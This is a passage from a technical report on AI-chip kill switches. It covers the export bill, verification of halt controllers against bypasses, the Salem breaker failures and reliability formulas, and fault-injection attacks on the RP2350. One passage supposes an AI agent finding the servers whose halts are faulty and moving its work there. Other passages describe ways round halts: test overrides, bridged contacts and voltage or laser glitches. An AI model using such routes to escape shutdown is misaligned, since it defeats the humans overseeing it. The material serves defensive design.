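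The bill came close to passing in late 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text released on December 8 included new chip-tracking requirements and that the House could vote on it that week. The clause about kill switches may not be in the final law, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

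Even if the Act passes, it won't put an off-switch in any chip. Huizenga's version also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, where the largest American AI companies do much of their work. To halt those chips by refusing them licences, a government would need a different law and a new kind of chip, which nobody has built yet.

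## Checking the design for a way round before manufacture

A manufacturer can't correct a chip's circuits with an update, so engineers look for mistakes while the design is still text. They describe the chip at the register-transfer level (RTL), specifying what each stored bit becomes at each clock tick. Software later converts this description into gates and wires.

Engineers do much of their checking by simulation. They run the chip's description on a computer with chosen inputs and compare the results with what the chip should do. This finds many bugs, but it covers only the cases they chose to run. A claim that a halt has no bypass applies to every case, so simulation alone can't support it.

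### Routes that miss the gate

The simplest alternative is to check only how the circuits connect, not what they do. The diagram shows a hypothetical accelerator, with arrows for the wires that carry data. When the halt is active, it closes gates A and B.

```
Host ------> Command queue --[gate A]--> Compute cores --> Results
Chip link -> Link buffer ----[gate B]--> Compute cores
Test port -----------------------------> Compute cores
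```

The designer looks for a bypass by deleting the two gated arrows and tracing every route that remains. If no input can still reach the results, the gates form what mathematicians call a cut. Here the test port still reaches the cores, so an input can reach the results even when A and B are closed. A third gate, on the test port, would complete the cut.

A single gate between the cores and the results would also be a cut, and a smaller one, but the cores would keep computing behind it and could release their stored answers when it opened. With gates on the inputs, the cores could still work on data they already hold. To show that computation stops, the designer should draw the clock or the power supply as another input and trace that too. This might reveal a second clock, used for factory tests, that reaches the cores without passing through the halt.

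*SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that converts a chip's list of gates and wires into a graph and extracts the paths between chosen inputs and outputs. The tool's purpose is to study induced faults, but a search for bypasses could start the same way, and would be easier because it only has to establish whether any ungated path exists.

In NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator design from Nvidia, requests to configure the accelerator enter through one module, which makes it a natural place for a gate. The module reads each request's address and forwards the request to one of 17 parts. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used AI to plan and write a set of tests for this module. They simulated 31 requests, and 30 reached their destinations without any check on whether the sender had permission. The other had an address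 that belonged to no part. The 50-bit requests have no field for the sender's privileges, so a check would have had little information to use.

Hasan and colleagues recommend blocking unauthorised requests at or before this entrance, which is much simpler than adding a check to all 17 parts. They don't claim that products containing NVDLA are vulnerable, because the surrounding chip may filter requests first. They tested only one module, in simulation, and report no formal proof. A halt at the same entrance would keep out new instructions, but the accelerator could still finish work it had already started.

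The designer can also trace the connections backwards from the wire that closes the gates to find everything that could affect it. If the trace finds no register that software can write to, software can't influence the halt through the connections in the design. If it finds one, that register may still be harmless, because a connection shows only that influence is possible. The designer then has to examine how the circuit behaves to find out whether it is.

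### Three properties of a halt

A behavioural check needs an exact statement of what the circuit must do. In the properties below, t is a clock cycle, 1 means on and 0 means off. The signal "enable" lets the cores run, and "restart" is on only when someone has completed an authorised reset.

- **The halt works in time.** If halt(t) = 1, then enable(t + N) = 0, where N is the number of cycles allowed.
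- **The halt lasts.** If enable(t) = 0 and enable(t + 1) = 1, then restart(t) = 1.
- **Software has no influence.** If two runs start in the same state and receive the same button presses and key turns, enable is the same in both, whatever the software does.

OpenTitan's engineers use a property much like the first one, according to the *Security Countermeasure Verification Framework*, documentation from the open-source hardware project Open Se Cura. When a protective circuit's error signal comes on, a fatal alert must follow within a set number of cycles, five by default. The engineers prove this mathematically for each circuit. They also include a check that fails if somebody adds a protective circuit without attaching the property.

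A designer who copied this property for a halt would need to change two things. The property requires the alert to come on but not to stay on, so a halt also needs the second property above. The check is suspended during a reset, which is sensible for an alert but would miss a reset that restarts halted cores.

### A controller with an override

Suppose a small controller on the chip has four states and follows these rules:

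| State | Enable | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | On | Stopping if the halt signal is on. Otherwise Running. |
| Stopping | On, so that a memory transfer can finish | Halted. |
| Halted | Off | Armed if someone turns the key and the halt signal is off. Otherwise Halted. |
| Armed | Off | Halted if the halt signal is on. Otherwise Running once the person releases the key, and Armed until then. |

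The controller starts in the Halted state when the power comes on. It turns off the cores two cycles after a halt signal, so N is 2.

The designer has also added an override for the factory, where chips have no key or button attached yet. A test program can set a register bit called "test", which makes the next state Running whatever the other signals are.

The controller has three inputs (halt, key and test), each either on or off. That makes eight combinations of inputs for each of the four states, or 32 cases. The engineers simulate normal operation, in which test is always off. The controller passes all 16 of those cases, but the engineers don't simulate the other 16, in which test is on.

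Model checking covers all 32. *NeuroAbs* (2026) describes it as systematically determining whether an RTL design complies with a stated property. The engineer supplies the design and the property, and the tool either proves that the property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks it. For the second property, the counterexample is two cycles long. In the first cycle, the controller is in Halted, the halt signal is on, nobody has touched the key and test is on. In the second cycle, it is in Running.

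A person could check 32 cases by hand, but the number of possible states doubles with every stored bit. A circuit with 300 stored bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so model checkers use logic to rule out huge numbers of them at once. Bounded model checking looks for a counterexample up to a set number of cycles, so a search limited to 50 cycles would miss a fault that first appears in the 51st. K-induction can cover runs of any length by showing that the property holds for the first k cycles, and that whenever it holds for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

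Like seL4's proofs, a proof about a circuit holds only under its stated assumptions, as *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) notes. If the engineer told the model checker to assume that test is always off, the checker would prove the second property even with the override still in place. A reviewer should therefore read the assumptions as carefully as the properties.

The designer repairs the controller by reversing the override, so that turning test on sends the controller to Halted. The factory can still run the cores, because its test machine connects directly to the chip's pins and can imitate the key. The first two properties now hold in all 32 cases.

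### What software can influence

The third property is harder to check because only comparing two runs can reveal a violation. *AKER* (2021), a method for checking access control on chips, calls such requirements information-flow properties and notes that they are harder to verify than ordinary ones.

Information-flow checks are worth the effort because they catch faults that the other two properties miss. For example, an engineer might add a remote reset by connecting a software-writable register to the key's wire. The second property would still hold, because the controller would restart only after a signal that looks like a turn of the key. An information-flow check would trace that signal back to the register.

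*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The more direct one takes two copies of the design, gives them the same trusted inputs and lets the untrusted inputs differ. If f is the circuit's output, p the trusted inputs, and s and s′ two sets of untrusted inputs, the check is whether f(p, s) = f(p, s′) for all p, s and s′. A model checker can then search for a case where the two outputs differ.

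The other way uses one copy of the design and adds a marker, called taint, to each signal. The engineer sets the marker on everything that software can write, and extra logic sets it on any signal those might affect. If the marker is set on the halt's output, software might be able to affect the halt. The logic also has to track indirect effects. In the original controller, the test bit is never copied into the state, but it determines what the state becomes. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) calls this an implicit flow.

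Taint tracking doesn't miss a real flow in the runs it examines, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose an AND gate lets the cores run only when software requests work and the controller's enable signal is on. A crude rule marks the gate's output whenever either input is marked, so it would always report that software can influence the cores. A precise rule leaves the output unmarked when enable is off, because the output is then off whatever the software requests.

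On the largest processor that Fan and colleagues tested, a leading method for tracking taint precisely made the design nearly six times as large and the simulation 144 times slower. Their own method adds precision only where it is needed to remove false alarms. Across all the processors they tested, it reduced the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times. Even so, a simulation with taint covers only the runs somebody tries, so the two-copy check is better for a small halt controller.

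The repaired controller fails the third property because software can still stop the cores by turning test on. This could annoy the owner, but it doesn't let anyone escape a halt. The designer can either remove the test bit or weaken the property so that it forbids software influence only while the controller is in Halted and nobody has turned the key. The repaired controller satisfies this weaker property. *Isadora* (2021), a tool that generates information-flow properties, likewise distinguishes flows that never happen from flows that happen only under certain conditions.

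### From the description to the chip

These proofs are about the RTL description. Synthesis, the step that converts the description into gates, can remove safeguards the designer added deliberately. Suppose the designer stores the halted state in two latches and stops the cores if either is set. In a chip without faults, the latches always hold the same value, so the synthesis software may merge them to save space. Comparing the gates with the description wouldn't reveal the loss, because the two behave identically until a fault occurs.

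OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* warn about this problem. They recommend using only a few of the possible bit patterns for a controller's states, spaced so that a single flipped bit can't turn one valid state into another. For example, a designer could store the four states above in six bits and make all 60 invalid patterns lead to Halted. But the synthesis software might delete the logic that handles the invalid patterns, because they never occur in normal operation.

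OpenTitan's designers therefore put the state bits in a building block that synthesis must not alter, and they check the gates after synthesis. Nasahl and colleagues used their tool to confirm that faults could not move OpenTitan's life cycle controller, which determines whether debugging is allowed, from its production state into a debug state undetected. They also found that a single fault could break the security of the chip's encryption circuit, and they contributed fixes. *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification*, by lowRISC, which manages the project, reports another flaw that formal analysis caught before manufacture, in the circuit that runs two processor cores in step and compares them.

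*Security Evaluation of Hardware Design Synthesis*, a study by Fraunhofer AISEC for Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, found that synthesis can weaken protections against physical attack or make them useless. It reports that protection against faults fell sharply as designers asked for a higher clock speed. The same RTL could produce chips with different levels of resistance. A manufacturer that moves a proven halt design to a new factory process or a faster clock therefore has to check the gates again.

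A proof about the RTL wouldn't cover factory test circuits that are added later, during synthesis. These circuits can be long chains that link the chip's stored bits, and anyone who could use one on the four-state controller could write Running directly into its state. OpenTitan's *Reset vs. Non-Reset Flops* says that production chips must protect both entry to this test mode and exit from it. The project's guidelines also call for a reset at each entry and exit, and for disabling the chains in production. A designer should repeat the search for ungated routes after synthesis has added the chains.

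The proofs also assume that every signal is a clean 0 or 1 that arrives before the next clock tick. Real voltages take time to change, and *Accelerating Hardware Verification with Graph Models* (2024) notes that RTL simulation doesn't model the timing of gates accurately. If someone presses a red button just as the clock ticks, the first latch to receive the signal may hover briefly between 0 and 1, and different parts of the controller may read it differently. Designers usually pass such a signal through two or more latches in a row to give it time to settle, which adds a few cycles to N. The proofs also don't cover an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage or alters the design at the factory.

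### Properties that nobody wrote

A model checker tests only the properties it is given. Ordinary properties usually come from the design's specification, but *CHARGE* (2026) points out that security properties often have no formal specification and depend heavily on the engineer's expertise. There can also be many properties to check. *AKER* generated 316 for one access-control design, 164 of them about information flow.

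Hardware hacking competitions give some idea of how well different checks work. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe searching a version of OpenTitan for bugs that the organisers had planted. One bug left test and debug functions switched on in the production state, much like the override in the four-state controller. Simulation found it because OpenTitan's own tests covered that case. Simulation also found an error signal that the organisers had delayed, the kind of fault that the first halt property would catch. An information-flow check found a path that let software read secret encryption keys. No single method found everything, so Paria and colleagues recommend combining them.

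AI is reducing the work needed to write properties and look for missing ones. *Assertain* (Tarek, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that did 61% better than GPT-5, a 2025 model, at generating correct security properties for 11 hardware designs. Hasan and colleagues, in their survey, found similar tools for nearly every stage of the work, from deciding what needs protection to suggesting repairs. They warn that engineers still need to confirm the results with simulation or proof, since a language model can produce a convincing property that is wrong.

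AI can also search for bugs directly. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a description of OpenTitan's intended protections and had them examine 100 files of its RTL. The agents reported five previously unknown security-relevant bugs, all of which the project's maintainers confirmed. The search cost about $146. *Mjolnir* counts a missing protection as a bug even if nobody has shown how to exploit it, and the details are being withheld until the maintainers have fixed the bugs. Still, OpenTitan has had years of public scrutiny and far more formal checking than most chips, and its lists of tests and properties had missed all five.

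These searches also miss bugs. MacDonald and colleagues tested their agents on the firmware of another security chip design, Caliptra. The firmware had 34 known bugs, and the agents found 17 of them with the better of two AI models. A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a design has no bypass, as is a failed break-in.

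## When the halt hardware fails by itself

A circuit that no program can change can still wear out. Relay contacts weld together, springs weaken and latches stick. A halt may also sit unused for years before anyone needs it. In February 1983, a shutdown system at a nuclear power plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, although it was hardwired, fail-safe and duplicated.

### The breakers at Salem

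Unit 1 of the Salem plant shuts down when its control rods drop into the reactor core. An electric current holds the rods up. It flows through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods.

According to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the reactor was starting up on February 22 when the water in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. About three seconds later the operators, who had seen the level dropping, shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators focused on the manual shutdown and missed the failure of the automatic one, so the plant started up again. On February 25 both breakers failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to stop the reactor.

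The owner re-examined the computer printout from February 22 only then, prompted by questions from NRC inspectors (Dircks, 1983, *Salem Restart Evaluation*). The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

The manual shutdown worked because each breaker had two opening mechanisms, and the operators' switch triggered both, while the automatic signal went to only one. In that one, a coil held a latch while it had power. Cutting the power was supposed to release the latch and let a lever push the breaker open. The other mechanism, the shunt trip, used a coil that needed power to open the breaker.

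The first mechanism was safer in a power failure, which would also shut the reactor down, but it was not fail-safe against friction. Its latches stuck, and the shunt trips, which were not fail-safe, opened the breakers instead. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, adds that the constant current heated the first mechanism's coil, which may have made the mechanism less reliable. A relay that holds a server's power on for years also carries constant current, so it may become less reliable in a similar way.

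Dircks attributes the failure mainly to wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. The plant had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. Nobody could determine the cause more precisely, because workers had lubricated the failed parts after the event and the fault wouldn't recur.

There had been warnings. One breaker at Salem's second unit failed a test in August 1982, and one failed during a real shutdown in January 1983. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions other failures of one breaker in a pair. Such a failure is easy to dismiss because the other breaker still shuts the plant down. After the January failure, workers cleaned and lubricated the breakers at both units but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. Unit 1's breakers worked on February 20, two days before they failed.

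The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (July 1983) directed plants with this kind of breaker to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. It also called for better maintenance and a review of every unplanned shutdown before the plant restarts.

A federal rule followed in 1984. The NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* requires backup equipment that is independent of the main shutdown system and "diverse" from it, meaning it works differently. At some types of plant, the backup must be able to cut power to the control rods. At plants like Salem, it must instead start an emergency water supply and stop the turbine, which limits the damage if the rods don't drop.

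### Failures that nobody notices

If the relay behind a server's red button sticks closed, the server keeps running normally, and nobody finds out until someone presses the button and the server doesn't stop. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. They look for such failures with periodic proof tests, which check whether a normally idle safeguard still works.

The usual calculation uses λ, the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and T, the number of hours between proof tests. The chance that the halt has failed rises roughly linearly from zero right after a successful test to about λT just before the next one. An emergency could happen at any point in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is λT/2.

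Suppose the server has two relays in series, each with its own button contact and wiring. Engineers call each relay, with its contact and wiring, a channel. Either channel can stop the server, so the halt fails only if both have failed. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed after t hours is (λt)², and the average over the whole interval T is (λT)²/3.

However, the channels may not fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards together, as neglected maintenance did at Salem. Engineers usually allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of all dangerous failures affects both channels at once. The average for two channels is then roughly **(λT)²/3 + βλT/2**.

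Lundteigen and Rausand derive these formulas in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives a longer version that also accounts for repair times and for faults that the equipment detects itself.

Suppose each channel has a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 1,100 years, and is tested every year (T = 8,760 hours). A halt with one channel would then fail in about one emergency in 2,300 (λT/2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴). With two channels and a β of 5%, meaning that 5% of failures have a shared cause, it would fail in about one in 45,000 (2.2 × 10⁻⁵). Independent failures contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ of that probability, and shared causes contribute 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, or nearly 99%.

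| Design | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two channels, 5% shared causes | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two channels, 1% shared causes | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, no shared causes | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The second channel makes the halt 20 times more reliable, compared with 1,700 times if there were no shared causes. A third identical channel would hardly help, because the shared causes would defeat it too. Reducing β would help more, for example by pairing the relay with a circuit that stops the clock, using parts from different manufacturers, and having different technicians maintain the two channels.

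These probabilities are for one server, and the chance that at least one halt fails is much higher across a whole data centre. If 10,000 servers have single-channel halts, about four of those halts will be out of order at any given time, and an order to stop every server has only about a 1 in 80 chance of stopping them all. With two channels per server, that chance is about 80%. A large site therefore also needs a way to cut the power further upstream, such as a breaker for each row of racks.

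Lundteigen and Rausand add the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic and the actuator to get the failure probability of the whole halt path, so a very reliable relay doesn't make up for a button that sticks.

The risk also depends on whether the machine keeps running during repairs. In one example, undetected failures give two channels a combined failure probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Running the machine without any protection during month-long repairs adds 1.5 × 10⁻³, nearly 60 times as much. An AI server can usually stay off until its halt is repaired, in which case the repair adds nothing to the probability.

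### Where the failure rate comes from

The formulas are simple, but the right numbers to put into them can be hard to find. After the Salem failures, Houston tried to work out in a memo how often the plant should test its breakers so that the shutdown system would be unavailable no more than 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the time.

Houston first treated the two breakers as one system, which had failed once in 250 years of reactor operation. The formula for one channel then called for a test every six days. The second calculation used 21 failures of individual breakers in 220 reactor-years, assumed that the breakers failed independently, and called for a test every 35 days. With the manufacturer's failure data, the interval was two and a half years. Houston warned that both models might be "grossly oversimplified".

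The six-day figure is the most informative of these because the one failure it counts was a common-cause failure, a kind the 35-day calculation leaves out. If a halt with two channels is given a very low failure probability, it is worth checking what value of β the designer used, and why.

The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, which covers American reactors of Salem's make from 1984 to 1995, later confirmed how much shared causes matter. It estimates that the automatic shutdown would fail about 2.2 times in 100,000 attempts, and that common-cause failures account for about 95% of that figure. By then, a pair of circuit cards that passed the signal to the breakers had replaced the breakers as the largest contributor. In 1989, maintenance work damaged both cards at one plant, though staff found the fault before the reactor restarted.

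The manual switch reduced the estimated probability of failure by about three quarters, mainly because its signal didn't go through those cards. A red button wired directly to its relay has the same advantage.

Even the estimate of 2.2 in 100,000 may be optimistic. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) compares a similar estimate, calculated from the failure rates of individual components, with the observed failure rate. Up to 1983, these reactors had one complete failure, at Salem, in 4,975 demands, or about 20 in 100,000. Including demands up to 1995 lowers the rate to about 10 in 100,000. The component estimate used only data from after Salem. The system may have improved that much, but one failure is too little evidence to be sure.

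The formulas also assume that λ stays constant and that each test leaves the equipment as good as new. Wear violates both assumptions. More frequent testing does not always help, because tests can cause wear and a technician may forget to reconnect something afterwards. The NRC rejected a plan to test Salem's shunt trips every week partly because of the wear that testing can cause.

### Integrity levels

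Manufacturers often summarise reliability with a safety integrity level (SIL) from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. For a safeguard that rarely has to act, SIL 1 requires an average probability of failure on demand below one in 10. The limit is one in 100 for SIL 2, one in 1,000 for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

By calculated probability alone, the single-channel halt in the example reaches SIL 3 and the two-channel halt reaches SIL 4. But the standard also limits the level according to how many faults the hardware can tolerate and what share of its failures are either safe or detected. If only half of a simple relay's failures are safe or detected, the standard's usual method limits one relay to SIL 1 and a redundant pair to SIL 2, whatever the calculated probability.

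IEC 61508 also covers design mistakes, which failure rates don't measure. The designer has to analyse the hazards, specify what the safeguard must do, control later changes and keep records throughout. Someone independent has to assess the work, and at SIL 4 that has to be a separate organisation. A relay with a SIL 3 certificate doesn't make the whole halt SIL 3, because the certificate doesn't cover the button, the wiring or the technician who maintains them.

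The formulas above apply only when demands are rare. The *Partial Proof Testing Example* from HSE, Britain's safety regulator, puts the limit at one demand a year. If an automatic detector stops a server every few weeks, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour then qualifies only for SIL 2, although the hardware hasn't changed.

### Halts that nobody wanted

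A failure rate can also be used to estimate how much time a training run would lose to false stops. Suppose each chip's halt stops the chip by mistake at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 114 years. A training run on 10,000 chips would then have one false stop about every 100 hours. If a single stopped chip interrupts the whole run, and restarting takes an hour, the run would lose about 1% of its time. With 100,000 chips, it would have a false stop about every ten hours and lose about 10%.

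Losses on that scale would make it very tempting to bypass the halt. False stops are expensive in the nuclear industry too, where the NRC's 2003 review put the cost of replacement electricity at $500,000 a day for two to six days after each one. The review also suggested that operators were under more pressure to avoid shutdowns than when the 1984 rule came in.

The industry's better response was to remove the causes of unnecessary shutdowns. Automatic shutdowns fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to about one every two years from 1997. This also made the reactors safer, because the shutdown system had fewer chances to fail.

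Adding a second channel makes false stops more common if either channel can stop the chip. Requiring both channels to agree makes false stops less common, but one stuck relay can then prevent a real stop. Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise in which the chip stops when any two of its three channels signal a stop, so one channel can fail without causing a false stop or preventing a real one.

Three relays, A, B and C, can do this without a computer. The designer gives the supply current three parallel paths, one through contacts on A and B, one through B and C, and one through A and C. If only A opens, current still flows through B and C. If A sticks closed but B and C open, every path is broken.

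The table compares these arrangements using the same failure rates and yearly tests as before. It assumes that 5% of false signals also have a shared cause, and that when only one channel signals a stop, technicians repair it within a day.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to stop a chip | Average time between false stops, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 hours |
| Two channels, either can stop the chip | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 hours |
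| Two channels, both must agree | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 hours |
| Three channels, two must agree | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 hours |

Voting with three channels is almost as safe as letting either of two channels stop the chip, and it reduces false stops by a factor of about 40. Nearly all the remaining false stops come from shared causes, such as a dip in the supply voltage shared by all three relay coils. Voting requires three relays and six contacts for every chip, so many designers would vote only on the signals from the detectors, which are more likely to raise a false alarm than a button is.

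A description such as "dual-channel" doesn't specify which arrangement a product uses. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* points out that one of the two-channel designs in IEC 61508 normally stops the machine only when both channels call for it, which favours keeping the machine running.

Voting also makes it easy to weaken a halt without anyone noticing. Suppose a technician disables a troublesome channel by bridging its contacts with wire. The two remaining channels now both have to vote to stop, so the halt is about 40 times more likely to fail, although the server runs as before and the red button still works when someone tries it. The designer should make a disconnected channel count as a vote to stop, and show clearly when a channel is out of service. Bridged contacts would still defeat both measures, so someone also has to inspect the contacts.

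### What the probabilities leave out

These figures all describe accidental failures. A β of 5% means that about one in 20 dangerous failures affects both channels. An attacker who wants both channels to fail will look for a method that works on both, and β doesn't measure how hard such a method is to find.

The average over time can also understate the risk. If about four halts in a data centre of 10,000 servers are not working, an accident is unlikely to happen on one of those four servers. But an AI agent that found out which servers they were, perhaps from a faulty sensor reading or a maintenance record, could move its work there.

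The safety controllers that attackers reprogrammed in the Saudi petrochemical plant each had three processors. The processors voted to protect against a random fault in any one of them, but the attackers could send the same new program to all three. A reader therefore can't tell from a failure probability or an integrity level which attackers a halt would withstand.

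## Faults induced on purpose

Someone who wants a halt to fail can use fault injection to make the chip compute wrongly for a moment. The chip may have no bugs, and a model checker may have proved that no input can bypass its halt. But the proof assumes that every circuit behaves as designed, and a fault makes that assumption false.

### Why a correct circuit can err

A chip's logic gives the right answer only while its voltage, timing, temperature and exposure to radiation stay within limits. At the A100's clock speed, a signal has about 0.7 nanoseconds to get through the gates between one latch and the next. Suppose the slowest signal normally takes 0.6 nanoseconds. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a brief dip in the supply might stretch this to 0.8, and the latch would store the wrong value. Shortening a clock cycle has the same effect, because it leaves the signal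 less time. Light and radiation instead release electric charge inside the silicon, and enough charge can flip a stored bit.

A disturbance can also leave a latch hovering between 0 and 1, as a badly timed button press can. *SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault injection, notes that no digital circuit can completely prevent or detect this state.

Most faults have no effect or crash the chip, and a crash stops the computation anyway. An attacker looks for the few faults that help. Suppose a program checks the signature on a licence, and the next instruction rejects the licence if the signature is wrong. If a fault makes the processor skip that instruction, the program accepts a forged licence. A hardwired controller has a similar weakness, because a flipped bit could change its state from Halted to Running without anyone turning the key. The disturbance might last only a few nanoseconds,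 but the cores would keep running until someone triggered the halt again.

### How close the attacker has to get

Causing a fault can be easy. Intel's *Software-based Thermal Glitching* mentions that players could make the Nintendo 64 and Sega Genesis game consoles misbehave by inserting a cartridge slightly askew. Useful faults take more control to produce, and the table compares four common ways to produce them.

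| What the attacker disturbs the chip with | Access needed | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | The wires that bring power to the chip, often after changes to the circuit board | Everything on that supply |
| Clock | The chip's clock input, which is harder to reach if the chip generates its own clock | Everything on that clock |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A small coil held close to the chip | Mainly the circuits near the coil |
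| Laser | The bare silicon, so the attacker has to remove part of the package | A very small group of transistors |

All four require someone to handle the server, and probably to take it to a workbench. A large accelerator is also awkward to attack because it sits under a heat sink and draws hundreds of amps. Most of the public evidence comes from much smaller chips.

### The RP2350 challenge

The most open test of a chip's defences against faults involved the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar and was launched by the British computer maker Raspberry Pi in August 2024. *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, by stacksmashing and nsr, calls it one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against faults. Its four glitch detectors can reset the chip when they sense a disturbance. Another circuit checks that the start-up program runs its steps in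 order, and adds random delays to make faults harder to time. One-time-programmable memory holds the keys and the permanent settings that determine which processor cores work and whether anyone can use the debug port.

Two security companies had tested the design for months before its release. Raspberry Pi still conceded in *Can you hack our new chip* that "everything is hackable given enough time and resources", and offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the chip's memory within a month.

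Nobody won Raspberry Pi's hacking contest by the original deadline, so the company extended it to the end of 2024 and doubled the prize. In January 2025 it announced four valid attacks, and a fifth that the security company Hextree had found outside the contest. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes all five, which all require physical access to the chip.

Aedan Cullen's attack re-enabled processor cores and a debug port that the chip's settings had permanently disabled. When the chip starts, a small circuit reads these settings from the one-time-programmable memory, along with a known test value used to detect power faults. Cullen found that the memory could keep returning the test value after losing power, so the circuit read that value as the settings. The value happened to mean "allow debugging", and the chip acted on it even though the fuses in the memory never changed.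 A designer should choose a test value that means "locked" when read as a setting.

Marius Muench made the chip run unsigned code by using a voltage fault to skip an instruction while the chip handled a restart command. The program that received the command had protection against faults, but the function that carried it out relied on that program to have checked everything. The glitch detectors didn't prevent the attack, partly because their designers had calibrated them for the chip's normal clock speed and this program ran more slowly, according to the *Security through Transparency* slides by Muench, Cullen and colleagues.

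Kévin Courdesses built a laser system on a limited budget and used it to make the chip run its signature check on the wrong data. The check approved a genuine program, and the chip then ran a different one. Hextree used two electromagnetic faults to stop the chip from locking part of its memory. The chip's glitch detectors sense disturbances only at their own locations, so a pulse aimed elsewhere may not trigger them.

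Cullen and Courdesses had to alter their chips irreversibly (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025, *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix*), but Hextree and Muench did not. In the main conference paper, Muench and colleagues count all five attacks as breaking the chip's guarantee that it will run only approved code.

### Reading the memory

In the remaining attack, engineers at the security company IOActive read the one-time-programmable memory without inducing a fault. They used a focused ion beam, an instrument that chip makers use to find defects. This matters for AI chips because two of Petrie's extra kinds of security block, unlike the main kind, would keep secrets in antifuses, the type of memory that IOActive read.

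IOActive could tell whether at least one bit in each pair of neighbours was a 1, but not which one. The suggested defence is to store every secret bit as either 01 or 10, so all pairs look the same. This doubles the memory needed, and an attacker who also edited the chip's circuits might still be able to separate the bits. Raspberry Pi therefore recommends storing a larger block of data and calculating the secret from all of it.

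Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that renting the equipment and an operator costs $400 to $600 an hour, and that the attack takes several days per chip. Three eight-hour days would cost about $10,000 to $14,000 per chip, or $96 million to $144 million for 10,000 chips. The billion-dollar secret project in Petrie's threat model could afford that. But an AI chip with thousands of separate secrets would take far longer to read, so the price for an RP2350 is at best a lower limit.

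### What the maker learned

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably despite random delays, and how much a laser attack costs. It made these errors even though it had designed the chip with such attacks in mind and paid specialists to test it.

IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* reports tests of the detectors. Engineers disturbed the chip's voltage while it ran a simple loop, and counted the faults that changed the result without triggering a detector. The detectors gave no meaningful protection at the two lowest sensitivity settings. Almost 7% of attempts succeeded at the next setting, and about one in 625,000 succeeded at the highest.

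The equipment could make about 30 attempts a second, so a success took less than six hours on average. IOActive stresses that the conditions were ideal, since the loop gave the engineers a vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles and they had full control of the chip. They estimate that a similar attack on a real product might take several months.

At the highest setting, faults that triggered any of the four detectors almost always triggered all four. This is reassuring if a disturbance affects the whole chip, but it also suggests that the detectors are far from independent, so a disturbance that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the others.

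A revised chip, the A4, came out in July 2025 (CNX Software, *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs*, 2025). According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the A4 fixes the flaws behind all four fault attacks but doesn't prevent IOActive's method of reading the memory. An intermediate revision, the A3, has only some of the fixes, and Raspberry Pi planned to use about 30,000 of these chips in its own boards. A buyer who relies on the fixes has to check the marking on the chip.

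The fixes required new wiring inside the chip, so they couldn't protect older chips. Owners could block Hextree's attack by disabling the program that loads updates over USB, but they would lose those updates. The company had no such remedy for Cullen's attack or the laser attack. If a halt depends on a chip, the owner therefore needs a plan for replacing that chip in every server.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

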